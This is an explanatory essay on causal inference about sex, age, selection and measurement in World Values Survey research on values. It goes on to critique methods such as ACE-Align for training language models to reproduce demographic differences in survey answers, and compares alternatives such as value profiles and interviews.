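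Matching on occupation also distorts the estimated effect of sex. Among managers, 88 percent of men and 77 percent of women value power. Among everyone else, the figures are 45 and 27 percent. A true effect of 20 points therefore looks like 11 points among managers and 18 among everyone else. Although occupation is not a mediator here, matching on it hides part of the effect because it selects people partly by whether they value power.

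A person's values may influence their religion, marital status and place of residence. Interviews with the same people before and after they changed jobs or moved would help establish whether the values or the change came first, but the World Values Survey does not include any.

### Birth year, age and survey year

Nobody's values can affect their birth year, so it does not have this problem. It has a different one, because, give or take a year,

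survey year = birth year + age

Values could vary with any of these. In an age effect, people change as they grow older. In a period effect, events change everyone at about the same time. In a cohort effect, people differ because of when they were born and what they grew up with. Suppose a rating depends on all three:

V = a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

For any number k, we can replace a with a + k, p with p − k and c with c + k. This changes the predicted rating by k × (age − survey year + birth year), which is zero. Infinitely many combinations of effects therefore fit the data equally well, however many people the researchers interview.

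Here are some invented ratings of tradition.

| | Surveyed in 2008 | Surveyed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1950 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Born in 1980 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Perhaps each later year of birth lowers the rating by 0.02 and nothing else affects it. Or perhaps birth year has no effect, each year of age raises the rating by 0.02, and each calendar year lowers everyone's by 0.02. In the second case, aging makes people more traditional while changing times make them less so, and the two effects cancel out.

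This problem arises in research on values. In the 1970s, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart found that younger Western Europeans were less materialist than their elders, meaning that they were less likely to put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a say in government. He attributed this mainly to the prosperity in which they had grown up, which would be a cohort effect. Later surveys counted against the alternative explanation that people become more materialist with age, because on the whole the same cohorts did not. But ageing could have made them more materialist while changing circumstances made everyone less so. Such period effects are certainly possible, since one of the survey items is about fighting rising prices, and more people will choose it when inflation is high. Inglehart's explanation is still more plausible to the extent that it doesn't need two trends to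 cancel out, but the surveys can't show that no cancelling took place, so this has to be assumed.

The ambiguity affects only straight-line trends. If people who came of age during a war differ sharply from those born just before and just after them, no combination of straight-line trends in age and survey year can produce that pattern.

The data can also answer the simpler question of how ratings differ between people born in different years. In the table, people born in 1980 rate tradition 0.6 lower than people born in 1950 surveyed in the same year. Under both explanations, people born thirty years later would also rate it 0.6 lower at the same age. Nobody can compare people who were born in different years but are the same age in the same survey year, because no such people exist. Even if a clinic waited thirty years to transfer a frozen embryo, the delay would change either the child's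 age at a given survey or the year in which the child reached a given age.

### Who gets into the sample

Chance makes the sexes comparable in a whole population, but not in a group that people enter partly because of their sex. Fawkes and colleagues discuss this problem using the law school data used by Kusner and colleagues. To treat sex as random among applicants, we would have to assume that the male applicants, if born female, would have been just like the female applicants. In the 1950s, for example, most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been women.

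They say the assumption could hold if the data covered everybody, as in a census, or a random sample of everybody. Otherwise, the influences on selection would have to cancel out exactly, which is hard to argue for.

In some datasets, we can prove that the assumption that selection leaves the sexes comparable is false. The Adult dataset, which computer scientists often use to study fairness, contains 48,842 people from the 1994 US census who worked a positive number of hours and earned more than 100 dollars a year. Women in the general population were about 48 percent as likely as men to be in it. If selection had left the sexes comparable, every kind of woman in the data would have been about 2.1 times as likely to be included had she been a man. That is impossible, because any woman who met the criteria already had a 100 percent chance of being included.

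The World Values Survey is designed to cover whole adult populations, so it is much less exposed to this problem than studies of employees or of students, who are common subjects in research on values. In an earlier example, 80 percent of female graduates but only 60 percent of male graduates were ambitious, because women faced more obstacles to getting a degree. Suppose ambition raises a person's rating of power by one point and being male raises it by 0.3. Male graduates will then rate power only 0.1 points higher than female graduates on average, compared with 0.3 points in a country without those obstacles.

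Migrants are also a selected group. Nilsen, Klungsøyr and Stigum (2023), in *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets*, explain when comparisons of immigrants' and natives' health should adjust for factors such as education. If the two countries have equally educated populations and immigrants differ only because educated people are more likely to move, adjusting for education removes a bias and leaves the total effect of country of birth. If the countries themselves differ in education, adjusting also removes part of that effect.

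Immigrants can hold the same values as natives even when the populations of the two countries differ. Suppose that 60 percent of graduates and 40 percent of other people value self-direction, wherever they were born. If half of natives are graduates, but only a fifth of people in the immigrants' country of origin are, the two populations value self-direction at rates of 50 and 44 percent. If half of those who migrate are graduates, immigrants will match natives, with or without adjustment for education. Researchers would need data on the people who stayed behind to find the 6-point difference. Comparisons between ethnic groups in a national survey may also partly reflect who chose to move, because these groups often include many immigrants and their children.

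### What the questions mean to different people

Respondents may also understand the same question differently, even when it asks about the attribute itself. *Best Practices for Collecting Gender and Sex Data* (2021) warns against assuming that all participants understand "biological sex" in the same way, since the phrase can refer to chromosomes or genitals at birth, among other things. These characteristics match for most people, so differing interpretations will usually have little effect on an average for all women, but they will have a much larger effect in a study of people whose characteristics don't match.

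Survey comparisons can miss differences in values between groups. A woman filling in Schwartz's portrait questionnaire might judge how much she cares about wealth by comparing herself with other women, and a man by comparing himself with other men. If everyone did this, the average answer would be the same for men and women, no matter how much the two groups differed in how much they care about wealth.

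To check whether a question measures the same thing in both sexes, researchers can see whether men and women who answer most questions about power similarly differ on one of them. If the women agree less often with the portrait of someone who wants expensive things, but agree with the other portraits as often as the men do, that portrait may mean something different to them. This check won't reveal a habit that affects answers to every question, such as always comparing oneself with others of one's own sex.

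### Do sex differences in values grow with gender equality?

All of these problems come up in the dispute over Schwartz and Rubel-Lifschitz's theory that gender equality frees men and women to follow different inborn preferences. They also predicted that in more equal countries both sexes would care more about benevolence, universalism, stimulation, hedonism and self-direction, and less about power, achievement, security and tradition. Representative samples from 25 countries and student samples from 68 supported their hypotheses, except those about tradition.

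Other research has found similar patterns for some traits but not others. According to *Linking gender differences with gender equality*, differences in personality, vocational interests and reading are also larger in more equal countries, while the gap in mathematics scores is unrelated to equality. *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox* (Herlitz, Hönig and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 articles and reanalysed 27 meta-analyses and large studies. Where living conditions were better, sex differences were larger in personality, verbal ability, memory for events and negative emotions, but smaller in mathematics, sexual behaviour and preferences about partners. Economic measures such as gross domestic product predicted the size of the differences best.

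That last finding is a problem for the claim that equality itself is responsible. Equal countries also tend to be rich, and neither equality nor wealth is randomly assigned to countries. Within each country, a person's sex is a matter of chance, so the raw gap in Sweden may be close to the total effect of sex there, and likewise in Pakistan. But to explain why the two effects differ, researchers need to compare countries, and those comparisons are confounded.

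The gaps may also be less comparable than they look. In the example of the ambitious graduates, the difference in power ratings rose from 0.1 to 0.3 as the obstacles to women's education disappeared, even though sex had the same effect throughout. Student samples could produce the whole pattern this way, so the 25 representative samples are better evidence.

Those samples don't rule out differences in how people answer. Where men and women lead separate lives, they may be more likely to compare themselves with their own sex, which would hide sex differences in the less equal countries. The value of d also depends on how widely answers spread. Suppose men rate power 0.3 points higher than women in two countries. If the standard deviation is 1.0 in the first country and 1.5 in the second, perhaps because more people in the second misread the questions, d will be 0.30 in the first and 0.20 in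 the second.

Following the same countries over time would remove some of these objections, since a country's language and religious history change slowly. The gap in benevolence between men and women has narrowed over time for reasons unconnected with gender equality, which does not fit the theory well. Even if equality does widen some gaps, inborn differences in preferences are only one explanation. Rich, equal countries might also treat boys and girls differently in ways that the usual indices of equality don't measure, since these tend to count things like seats in parliament and years of schooling.

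## Attribute effects as training targets for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. A researcher can therefore give it a survey question together with a persona, a demographic description such as "a married woman in rural Egypt", and read off the probability of each answer. If the model represents such women accurately, these probabilities will be close to the shares of such women who chose each answer in a real survey. This accuracy matters for value alignment, which means making an AI system act in keeping with the values of the people it serves or represents, because a model that treats all Egyptians as alike will represent many of them badly.

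*ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reproduce the differences between personas. ACE stands for "attribute causal effect", and the "effects" are matched contrasts from the World Values Survey. In the invented college example, such a contrast had the opposite sign to the total effect of sex. This raises the questions of whether ACE-Align's targets are effects and whether it matters if they aren't.

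### How the training works

Each persona has a country and four attributes with two values each: gender (male or female), education (college or no college), residence (urban or rural) and marital status (married or not). This makes sixteen personas per country. Luo and colleagues take two personas that differ in one attribute, such as a man and a woman who are both urban, married and college-educated, and compare how they answer the same question in the survey and in the model.

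Suppose the question is how important religion is in the person's life. The percentages below are invented.

| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, women | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Survey, men | 35 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Survey shift | +10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Running total | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Model, women | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Model, men | 35 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Model shift | +25 | −10 | −10 | −5 |
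| Running total | 25 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The shift for each answer is the women's percentage minus the men's. Because the answers have an order, the running totals add up the shifts from left to right, which makes larger moves along the scale count for more. Moving ten points of probability from "very" to "rather" changes one running total, while moving them from "very" to "not at all" changes three.

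With D(k) for the running total at answer k and K for the number of answers, the loss for this pair of personas is

(1/K) × Σ |D_model(k) − D_survey(k)|

Here the running totals differ by 15, 5, 0 and 0 points, so the loss is 5 points. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs and questions.

A model can match the shifts and still get the answers themselves wrong. For example, if 45 percent of women and 35 percent of men in the survey called religion very important, a model that produced 75 and 65 percent would match the shift exactly but be 30 points too high for both. Luo and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which they call anchoring. For each persona, it is −log p(m), where m is the most common answer in the survey and p(m) is the probability the model gives it.

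The anchoring loss is a crude guide because it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on one answer. In the example, "very important" is the most common answer for both sexes, so anchoring alone would push both towards 100 percent and erase the difference between them. If instead 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agreed with a statement, anchoring alone would stretch the 20-point difference towards 100 points.

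Training makes two passes through the data, the first with only the anchoring loss and the second with only the shift loss.

### What it achieved

Luo and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on 14 countries. The test questions for 11 countries came from a different survey, the International Social Survey Programme. That survey has no comparable data for Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, so they tested those countries on the fifth of the World Values Survey data that they had held out from training.

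The score runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means the model's probabilities match the survey's percentages on every question. With one attribute in the persona, training raised the average from 81.25 to 85.87. If every question had four answers, the model's probabilities would have been an average of 0.56 steps away from the survey before training and 0.42 after. With all four attributes, the gain was 4.82 points. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, gained about 5.8 points.

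Luo and colleagues also compared ACE-Align with other ways of training the small model, including two ablations, which are versions of ACE-Align with one part removed.

| Alternative | ACE-Align's lead, one attribute given | Lead, four given | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.62 | 4.82 | yes |
| Anchoring loss only | 5.57 | 6.09 | yes |
| Shift loss only | 3.19 | 3.07 | yes |
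| PPO | 5.45 | 5.27 | yes |
| DPO | 4.31 | 4.12 | yes |
| GRPO | 2.02 | 2.61 | no |
| SimLLM | 1.38 | 1.64 | no |

The model did worse with anchoring alone than with no extra training, and the shift loss alone helped by less than two points, but combining them produced the full gain. A plausible reason is that anchoring moves each persona towards roughly the right answer but makes the model put far too much probability on it. If two personas both give the same answer nearly 100 percent of the time, they can't differ by ten points, so matching the shifts forces the model to spread its probability out again.

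The bottom two rows matter most for deciding whether "attribute effects" are a good target. PPO, DPO and GRPO are standard methods of training a model by reward or preference. In this comparison, PPO and DPO favoured more common answers, while GRPO rewarded answers that the model was choosing less often than people do, which pushes it towards the whole distribution of survey answers. SimLLM, an existing method, also trains a model on that distribution. After Luo and colleagues corrected for making 36 comparisons, ACE-Align clearly beat every alternative except GRPO and SimLLM. Much of its advantage over the others may therefore come from using more of the survey than the most common answer, and not from using contrasts in particular.

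The evidence for this isn't uniform. On another small model, Qwen3-8B, GRPO did slightly worse than no extra training and five points worse than ACE-Align.

ACE-Align also narrowed the gap between rich and poor countries. Averaged over personas of different detail, the Global North's lead over the Global South fell from 3.40 to 1.11 points on the World Values Survey and from 2.53 to 0.85 on the other survey. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries and found a similar gap across language models, which simulate the populations of wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. It also found that methods that raise average accuracy often fail to make it more equal, so the narrowing counts in ACE-Align's favour.

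The size of the gains depends heavily on the test. Luo and colleagues found a gain of 8.7 points with one attribute when they tested the eleven non-African countries on held-out World Values Survey data, but less than 6 on the other survey. For predicting how Egyptians would answer a question that no survey has included, the gain is likely to be closer to the smaller figure.

### A word in a prompt and a difference between people

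In an early version of the paper, Luo and colleagues used Pearl's do-operator to write both the model's shift and the survey's shift, as if each showed what happens when someone sets an attribute. To justify this, they assumed that holding the country, the question and the other attributes fixed removes all confounding, an assumption they called an "operational approximation". In the current version, they state that the contrasts are not causal effects in the real world.

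They are right about the survey, but the model's shift is a causal effect. A researcher can change "man" to "woman" in the prompt, leave every other word alone and run the same program again. She then observes both potential outcomes for the same unit, which Holland's Fundamental Problem rules out for people. Even Holland would have to accept the word as a cause, since anyone can apply it as a treatment. But its effect is on a program's output. The program has no sex, and the procedure doesn't change any person's sex.

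The two quantities that the training makes equal are therefore different in kind:

Model: P(answer | do(prompt says "woman"), rest of prompt) − P(answer | do(prompt says "man"), rest of prompt)

Survey: P(answer | woman, other attributes) − P(answer | man, other attributes)

Changing a demographic word in a language model's prompt tests how the same model responds to different words, while an association between a demographic attribute and values comes from comparing different people. It is reasonable to build a model whose response to the word reproduces that association, but doing so does not make the association a causal effect, however closely the numbers match.

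Luo and colleagues also ran a placebo test on the untrained model, using personas from the United States. They changed education in some prompts and something irrelevant in others, such as whether the respondent was "A" or "B". Changing education moved the answers six to nine times as far as changing the irrelevant detail. This is good evidence that the model responds to the meaning of the words and not just to any change in the text, but it is not evidence that going to college changes anyone's values, because a model that had learned only stereotypes about graduates would also pass the test.

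"Changing the gender" in a prompt can mean several things. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen et al., 2025) compared nine ways of giving a model a persona. Some prompts told the model that it was a Hispanic woman, some asked it to think of a Hispanic woman, and others put the information in an imaginary interview. Some named the group, and others only implied it, for example with "Ms. Garcia". The choice of prompt changed how stereotyped the model's self-descriptions were and how closely its survey answers matched those of real people. Interviews and names generally worked better than direct labels. ACE-Align uses a single template that states each attribute outright, so its shifts are effects of that wording.

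### Which of the four attributes are immutable

Only gender is a candidate. The other three attributes raise the ordinary question of whether the survey comparison has accounted for confounders. It clearly hasn't, since age, for example, is not among the attributes.

This matters a great deal for marital status, because Luo and colleagues group single, divorced, separated and widowed people together as "not married". Suppose that in some country most unmarried rural women without a degree are elderly widows, while most unmarried urban graduates are under thirty. If people rate tradition higher as they get older and marriage makes no difference, being unmarried will seem to make the first group more traditional and the second group less so. The model will learn both "effects", which would correctly predict how such women answer but would be useless as advice about what marriage does to people.

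Specifying more attributes also makes the gender comparison worse. Luo and colleagues train on personas with all four attributes to hold as much as possible constant. But education, residence and marital status are all determined after sex, so, as in the college example, the raw difference between men and women would be closer to an effect of sex than these contrasts are.

### The loss needs no causal claim

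If a model exactly reproduces the survey's distribution of answers for every persona, it also reproduces the difference between women's and men's percentages, so the shift loss is zero. This holds whether sex causes all, part or none of that difference, because the loss measures only whether the model agrees with the survey.

Conversely, a model that matches all the "effects" also matches all the distributions, except for the country's general level, which the anchoring loss sets only roughly. The sixteen personas in a country form 32 pairs that differ in one attribute. If the model matches the shift in every pair, any remaining error must be the same for all sixteen personas, because different errors within a pair would make its shift wrong. If one persona's distribution were correct, the other fifteen would therefore be correct too.

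So Luo and colleagues could delete the word "causal" from the method's name without changing any code. Their results would stand, because the score compares distributions of answers and involves no causal quantity either. But they could not justify using the trained model to find out what would happen to people's values if their attributes changed.

### Ten respondents

The method drops a pair of personas for a given question if fewer than ten respondents match either one. This is a very low bar. If about half of each group agrees with a statement, the standard error of the difference between two groups of ten is

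√(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. The median sex difference in Schwartz and Rubel's data, a d of 0.15, corresponds to a difference of about 6 points, such as 50 percent against 56. With ten people in each group, a true difference of 6 points would come out with the wrong sign about 39 percent of the time. To bring the standard error down to 3 points, a survey would need roughly 560 people in each group.

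Most groups have more than ten people but are still too small for precise estimates. The data include 1,200 people from Egypt. If they are spread evenly, each persona has 75 people, which gives a standard error of about 8 points. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared models with groups of people who had rated texts, and used at most two attributes per persona because narrower groups contained too few people for a stable comparison.

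The loss also gives a pair with ten respondents on each side the same weight as a pair with two hundred. Weighting each pair by its precision would be an easy improvement.

In the method's defence, a model does not have to memorise each contrast. The survey has 240 questions by the paper's count, so 14 countries supply up to about 107,000 pairs. If the model learns only what many pairs have in common, much of the random error will cancel out. This works if women differ from men in similar ways across questions and countries. It works less well for differences peculiar to one country or one combination of attributes, which a method for representing variety within cultures is supposed to capture.

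### New combinations of attributes

The best argument for training on shifts is that they might be reusable. If each attribute moved the answers by the same amount whatever the other attributes were, a model would need only one persona's answers and four shifts to work out the answers of all sixteen personas, including combinations it had never seen.

Luo and colleagues tested this by leaving two combinations out of the training data: married urban women with a college education, and unmarried rural men without one. ACE-Align still did well on both. But the test was fairly easy, because the two combinations differ in all four attributes, so for each one the training data included four neighbours that differed from it in only one attribute. A model could do well by assuming that people resemble their nearest neighbours, and a model trained on the neighbours' distributions could do that just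 as easily.

An attribute's effect may also change as a persona gets more detailed. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a statement about one trait moves a model's answers when it stands alone and when it is part of a long profile. In models tested before instruction training, the trait kept only 2 to 10 percent of its influence inside the profile. Prompt length might explain some of this, and signals this small are sensitive to rounding errors in the computation. Still, a model that has learned how "rural" shifts answers in a four-attribute persona may respond quite differently to "rural" in a page-long biography.

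The effects of attributes on people's values need not be additive either. In the invented example of home language and neighbourhood, changing both had a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of changing each alone, so nobody could have predicted the combined effect from the separate ones.

### Exaggerated and reversed differences

Comparing shifts is more clearly useful for diagnosing a model's errors. Luo and colleagues classify each difference by whether the model gets its direction wrong, exaggerates it, understates it or comes close to the survey. For the United States, the untrained model often got the direction wrong, and ACE-Align greatly reduced these errors.

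Other researchers find that exaggeration is common. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama) demographic profiles of real respondents to the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explained, both among the real respondents and in each model's answers.

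| Question | Attribute | Variation explained, people | Variation explained, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should men earn and women look after the home? | Political views | about 10% | 60 to 69% |
| Confidence in people running banks | Political views | about 1.5% | up to about 67% |

The models also produced large differences where real groups barely differed. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, groups with different levels of education were 74 points apart in Sonnet's answers but less than 5 points apart in reality. Across all questions, the models typically made the gaps between groups two to four times too large, and the larger models did no better than the small one.

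Some of this exaggeration may come from how Chen and colleagues prompted the model. In one version, the model had to predict a single answer. Suppose 60 percent of conservatives and 40 percent of liberals agree with a statement, and the two groups are the same size. Political views then explain 4 percent of the variation. A model that always gave the most likely answer would have every conservative agree and every liberal disagree, so political views would explain 100 percent. Each prediction would be the best available, but the simulated population would exaggerate the political divide. The exaggeration also appeared when the model had to give a probability for every answer, so single-answer predictions can't be the whole explanation.

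The same arithmetic applies to training on the most common answer, as ACE-Align does in its first pass. Its second pass is a sensible way to fix a problem that the first can cause.

Occhipinti and colleagues found all the main kinds of error in one study. They asked 23 open models to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, with and without a demographic profile, and compared the results with ratings by real people. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found texts 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but a Black profile raised instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Asian raters found texts slightly less polite than the average rater did, while an Asian profile raised the models' politeness ratings. Women's ratings of offensiveness were almost exactly average, but a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

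The politeness results show why it helps to look at shifts as well as overall accuracy. Without a profile, the models rated texts as much less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58. Adding almost any profile raised the ratings and so brought them closer to the group's. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the profiled group differed from everyone else, so accuracy alone would have overstated how well the profiles worked.

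Errors in the direction of a group difference are also hard to correct afterwards. Zhou and colleagues found that models got the direction of differences between American groups right 57 to 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95 percent of the time. Lowering a model's confidence uniformly improved its overall fit but could not correct the order of the groups.

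These are good reasons to compare a model's shifts with a survey's, and perhaps to train on the survey's shifts, but none of them requires the survey's shifts to be causal effects. For example, "the model exaggerates the difference between conservatives and liberals" is a claim about two associations, and it would still be true if political views had no influence on attitudes to banks.

Even a model without these errors would predict individuals poorly, because people within each group vary so much. On the World Values Survey questions, Chen and colleagues' models were 14 to 22 points less accurate at predicting a person's individual answers than a simple table of the most common answers among people with similar demographics. A person's own stated values may predict their answers better, which is the idea behind value profiles.

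### What else changes when the prompt changes

A user might want to use a trained model to answer a causal question. For example, a ministry could have the model answer as a rural woman without a college education, then change the persona to a college graduate and treat the difference in answers as a forecast of the effect of more education.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrate the problem in a simpler setting. For each of 40 products, they told a version of GPT-4o mini that it was a customer looking at the product in a grocery shop, and varied the price from zero to twice the usual one. When they asked the model to fill in other details, it gave a higher price on the customer's last visit, a higher price for the rival brand and a later expiry date when the product's price was higher. In a real experiment, changing the price tag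 would not change any of these details.

As a result, the simulated purchases were implausible. About 1,000 people who answered the same questions bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers bought most at mid-range prices and less at low ones.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. "The price is 5 dollars" can mean that someone has set the price to 5 dollars, or that it happens to be 5 dollars. Only the second reading carries information about the shop and its other prices. The correct response differs between the two readings, so a single response must be wrong for at least one of them, however capable the model is.

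"You have a college education" is ambiguous in the same way. If the woman happens to have a degree, she probably also had richer parents and a better school. If a government programme gave her one, she may have had neither. The survey contrast includes these unrecorded differences, so ACE-Align trains the model towards the "happens to have" reading. That reading is correct for predicting how rural graduates answer surveys. But the ministry is asking what would change if it gave women degrees, and better training makes the model more reliably give it the survey prediction instead.

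Adding more detail to the persona is only a partial solution. When Gui and Toubia fixed the rival brand's price, the model's simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and never bought it otherwise. In another test, describing customers by 14 demographic characteristics produced predictions of the share of buyers that were wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how reluctantly each person spent money cut the error to 9.7 points, but adding ten more characteristics raised it back to 20.3. Gui and Toubia suspect that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. This might also be one reason models exaggerate the importance of a persona's politics or gender.

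Telling the model about the experiment worked better. When the prompt explained that the price was drawn at random, the average error fell from 53 to 40 points, and the explanation still helped after the model had been trained on real answers. A ministry could similarly tell the model that the woman got her university place through a lottery, and check the model's forecasts against people who had won and lost such lotteries.

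For sex, the two readings are nearly the same if the persona gives only sex and country, because chance determines sex at conception. A model that reproduced the raw gap between Egyptian men and women would be about right on either reading. The readings differ once the prompt also specifies education, residence and marital status, as ACE-Align's training personas do. For ancestry, they differ even in the shortest prompt, because ancestry is not randomly assigned.

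## What could replace attribute effects as a target

ACE-Align's targets are not effects of attributes, and what a model should match instead depends on what it is for. A pollster who simulates a population needs to know how answers vary within each group. An assistant that helps one Egyptian woman plan her retirement should match what she cares about, regardless of what other Egyptian women care about. An auditor looking for stereotypes needs the real differences between groups, to compare with those the model produces.

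There are four main candidates.

| Target | Claim | Data needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers within each group | People with these attributes answer like this | A large survey | Small groups; poor guesses about individuals |
| Effects of an experience or policy | This experience changes what people value | An experiment or something close to one | Few known cases, which may not apply elsewhere |
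| What a person has said or chosen | This person cares about these things | An interview, a survey or past choices | Cost and privacy; people may act differently from what they say |
| Result of a collective procedure | The participants want the system to behave like this | A vote or a discussion | Unrepresentative participants; organisers who ignore the result |

### Answers within each group

The smallest change would be to keep the survey data and drop the causal claim. The target would then be a description, such as the percentages of married rural Egyptian women who chose each answer.

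*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes people in much more detail than ACE-Align does. Its profiles combine eleven attributes, including country, income, occupation, religion and language. The data are answers to 16 World Values Survey questions in ten countries. To avoid disagreement within groups, *DVMap* keeps a profile's answer to a question only if everyone with that profile gave the same answer, which leaves 56,152 examples.

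This rule is less strict than it sounds. Only about 33 percent of the samples share a profile with another, and a person with a unique profile can't disagree with anyone. Very small groups can easily agree by chance. If people with a certain profile are evenly split between two answers and the survey includes two of them, they will give the same answer half of the time, and the pair will enter the training data as a consensus. The rule also discards groups that are visibly divided, although an accurate description of such a group would show the division.

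The filter improved Zhu and colleagues' results. A small model, Qwen3-4B, correctly predicted 44.3 percent of answers before training, 46.5 percent after training that included the majority answers of divided groups, and 47.9 percent after training on unanimous answers only. But they took the test profiles from the same filtered data, so the test left out cases where people with the same profile disagreed. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, was given eleven facts about each person and correctly predicted 48.6 percent of answers.

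Zhu and colleagues also return to causal language. To check whether their model had learned a "causal mapping" from demographics to values, they swapped high and low income in 5,446 profiles and left the other ten attributes alone. The swap changed the model's answers about subjects such as religion and trust less often after training than before. This may make the model a steadier predictor, but a model that ignored income would be even steadier. The test can't show whether a change in income would alter anyone's religious values.

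A description also depends on which attributes it includes. Many studies of language models classify people only by country. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial models' answers to questions about values and opinions with those of 50,116 people from 29 European countries and Israel. They scored how closely each model matched each person, from 0 to 1. Country alone explained 7 to 28 percent of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. This was about as much as 15 other attributes explained together, or more. Country and the other attributes combined explained 28 to 43 percent.

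The differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted every country to have roughly the same mix of the other attributes. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The differences therefore did not arise because some countries have more graduates or fewer religious people, and someone describing Europeans needs both country and the other attributes.

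These percentages show how much of people's agreement with a model their country explains, not how much of their values it explains. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a country where everyone answers 3 and a country where everyone answers 7 will both score 0.82, although their opinions are four points apart. The percentages also depend on the questions. For most of the models, country explained much less on Schwartz's portraits alone than on the full set, which also covered subjects like climate change and European unification.

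Models can already describe groups fairly well. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which uses no interviews, predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model. On new questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5 percent of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution, a useful improvement for a pollster over the 5.6 percent that would have to change if every group were given the national figures.

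### Effects of experiences and policies

To predict how longer schooling would change people's values, a ministry needs an estimate of schooling's effect, which descriptions like these can't provide. Claims about such effects are coherent even on Holland's view. One example is the Vietnam draft lottery's effect on political attitudes. Another is the effect of childhood conditions, which VanderWeele and Robinson's weaker reading of a race coefficient depends on.

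Researchers know of few such effects on values, and each one is expensive to find. If an experience changed how important people consider power by a d of 0.1, an experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, and it might have to follow them for years. Nobody could run an experiment for every survey contrast that ACE-Align uses, and a result from one country might not hold in another.

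Language models may not be a reliable way to supply the missing effects, because they can exaggerate them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran five published experiments on 1,052 American adults and had a model simulate the same people. When the model had only their demographics, the simulated effects were typically 8.2 times too large. When it also had their interviews and survey answers, they were 4.9 times too large. In one experiment, the real effect was indistinguishable from zero (d = 0.04), but the demographic simulation produced a clear effect (d = 0.23).

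The simulations were much better at distinguishing larger effects from smaller ones. With interviews and surveys, the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, although five experiments are too few to rely on this heavily. A ministry might use a model to choose which programmes to test, but it would still have to test them. These experiments measured immediate reactions, such as how much people blame someone for an act, which are probably easier to simulate than a lasting change in values.

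### What a person has said or chosen

An assistant helping a single user often needs neither group averages nor the causes of that user's values. If a user has said that she wants to stay near her grandchildren, the assistant can take this into account without knowing whether her sex, her upbringing or something else made her care about them.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one model reads some of a person's past ratings, such as how toxic they found various comments, and writes a short description in ordinary language of the values that might explain those ratings. A second model reads this description, called a value profile, and predicts how the person will rate other items.

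To compare value profiles with demographics, Sorensen and colleagues measured how much each improves the predictions:

usable information = average loss without it − average loss with it

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If a profile raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.6, it supplies log₂(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits, of information.

The six datasets covered American and British opinions, hate speech, toxicity, moral judgements and preferences between chatbot replies. On the four largest, value profiles kept more than 70 percent of the usable information in the ratings they were based on. Demographics generally supplied little information, and less than value profiles in every dataset that included demographics except the one on American opinions. Combining the two generally worked best.

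The useful attribute in that exception was political affiliation. Surveys record it alongside age and sex, but people choose their politics, often because of what they value. So the result is weak evidence for using attributes that people don't choose.

Sorensen and colleagues also tried grouping people by their value profiles. Two groups were enough to keep 60 percent of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51 percent about American opinions. Groups formed this way predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of a similar size. So even someone who wants to represent a population rather than its individual members doesn't have to divide it by sex, age or ethnicity.

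### Interviews

Park and colleagues collected far more information about each person. An AI system interviewed each participant aloud for about two hours, asking about their life story and their views on society. Participants also filled in surveys and answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey without seeing those answers.

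| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing people's demographics hardly improved guesses about their views. There can still be real differences between groups. If 58 percent of women and 52 percent of men agree with a statement, the best guess is that any given person agrees, whether or not you know their sex.

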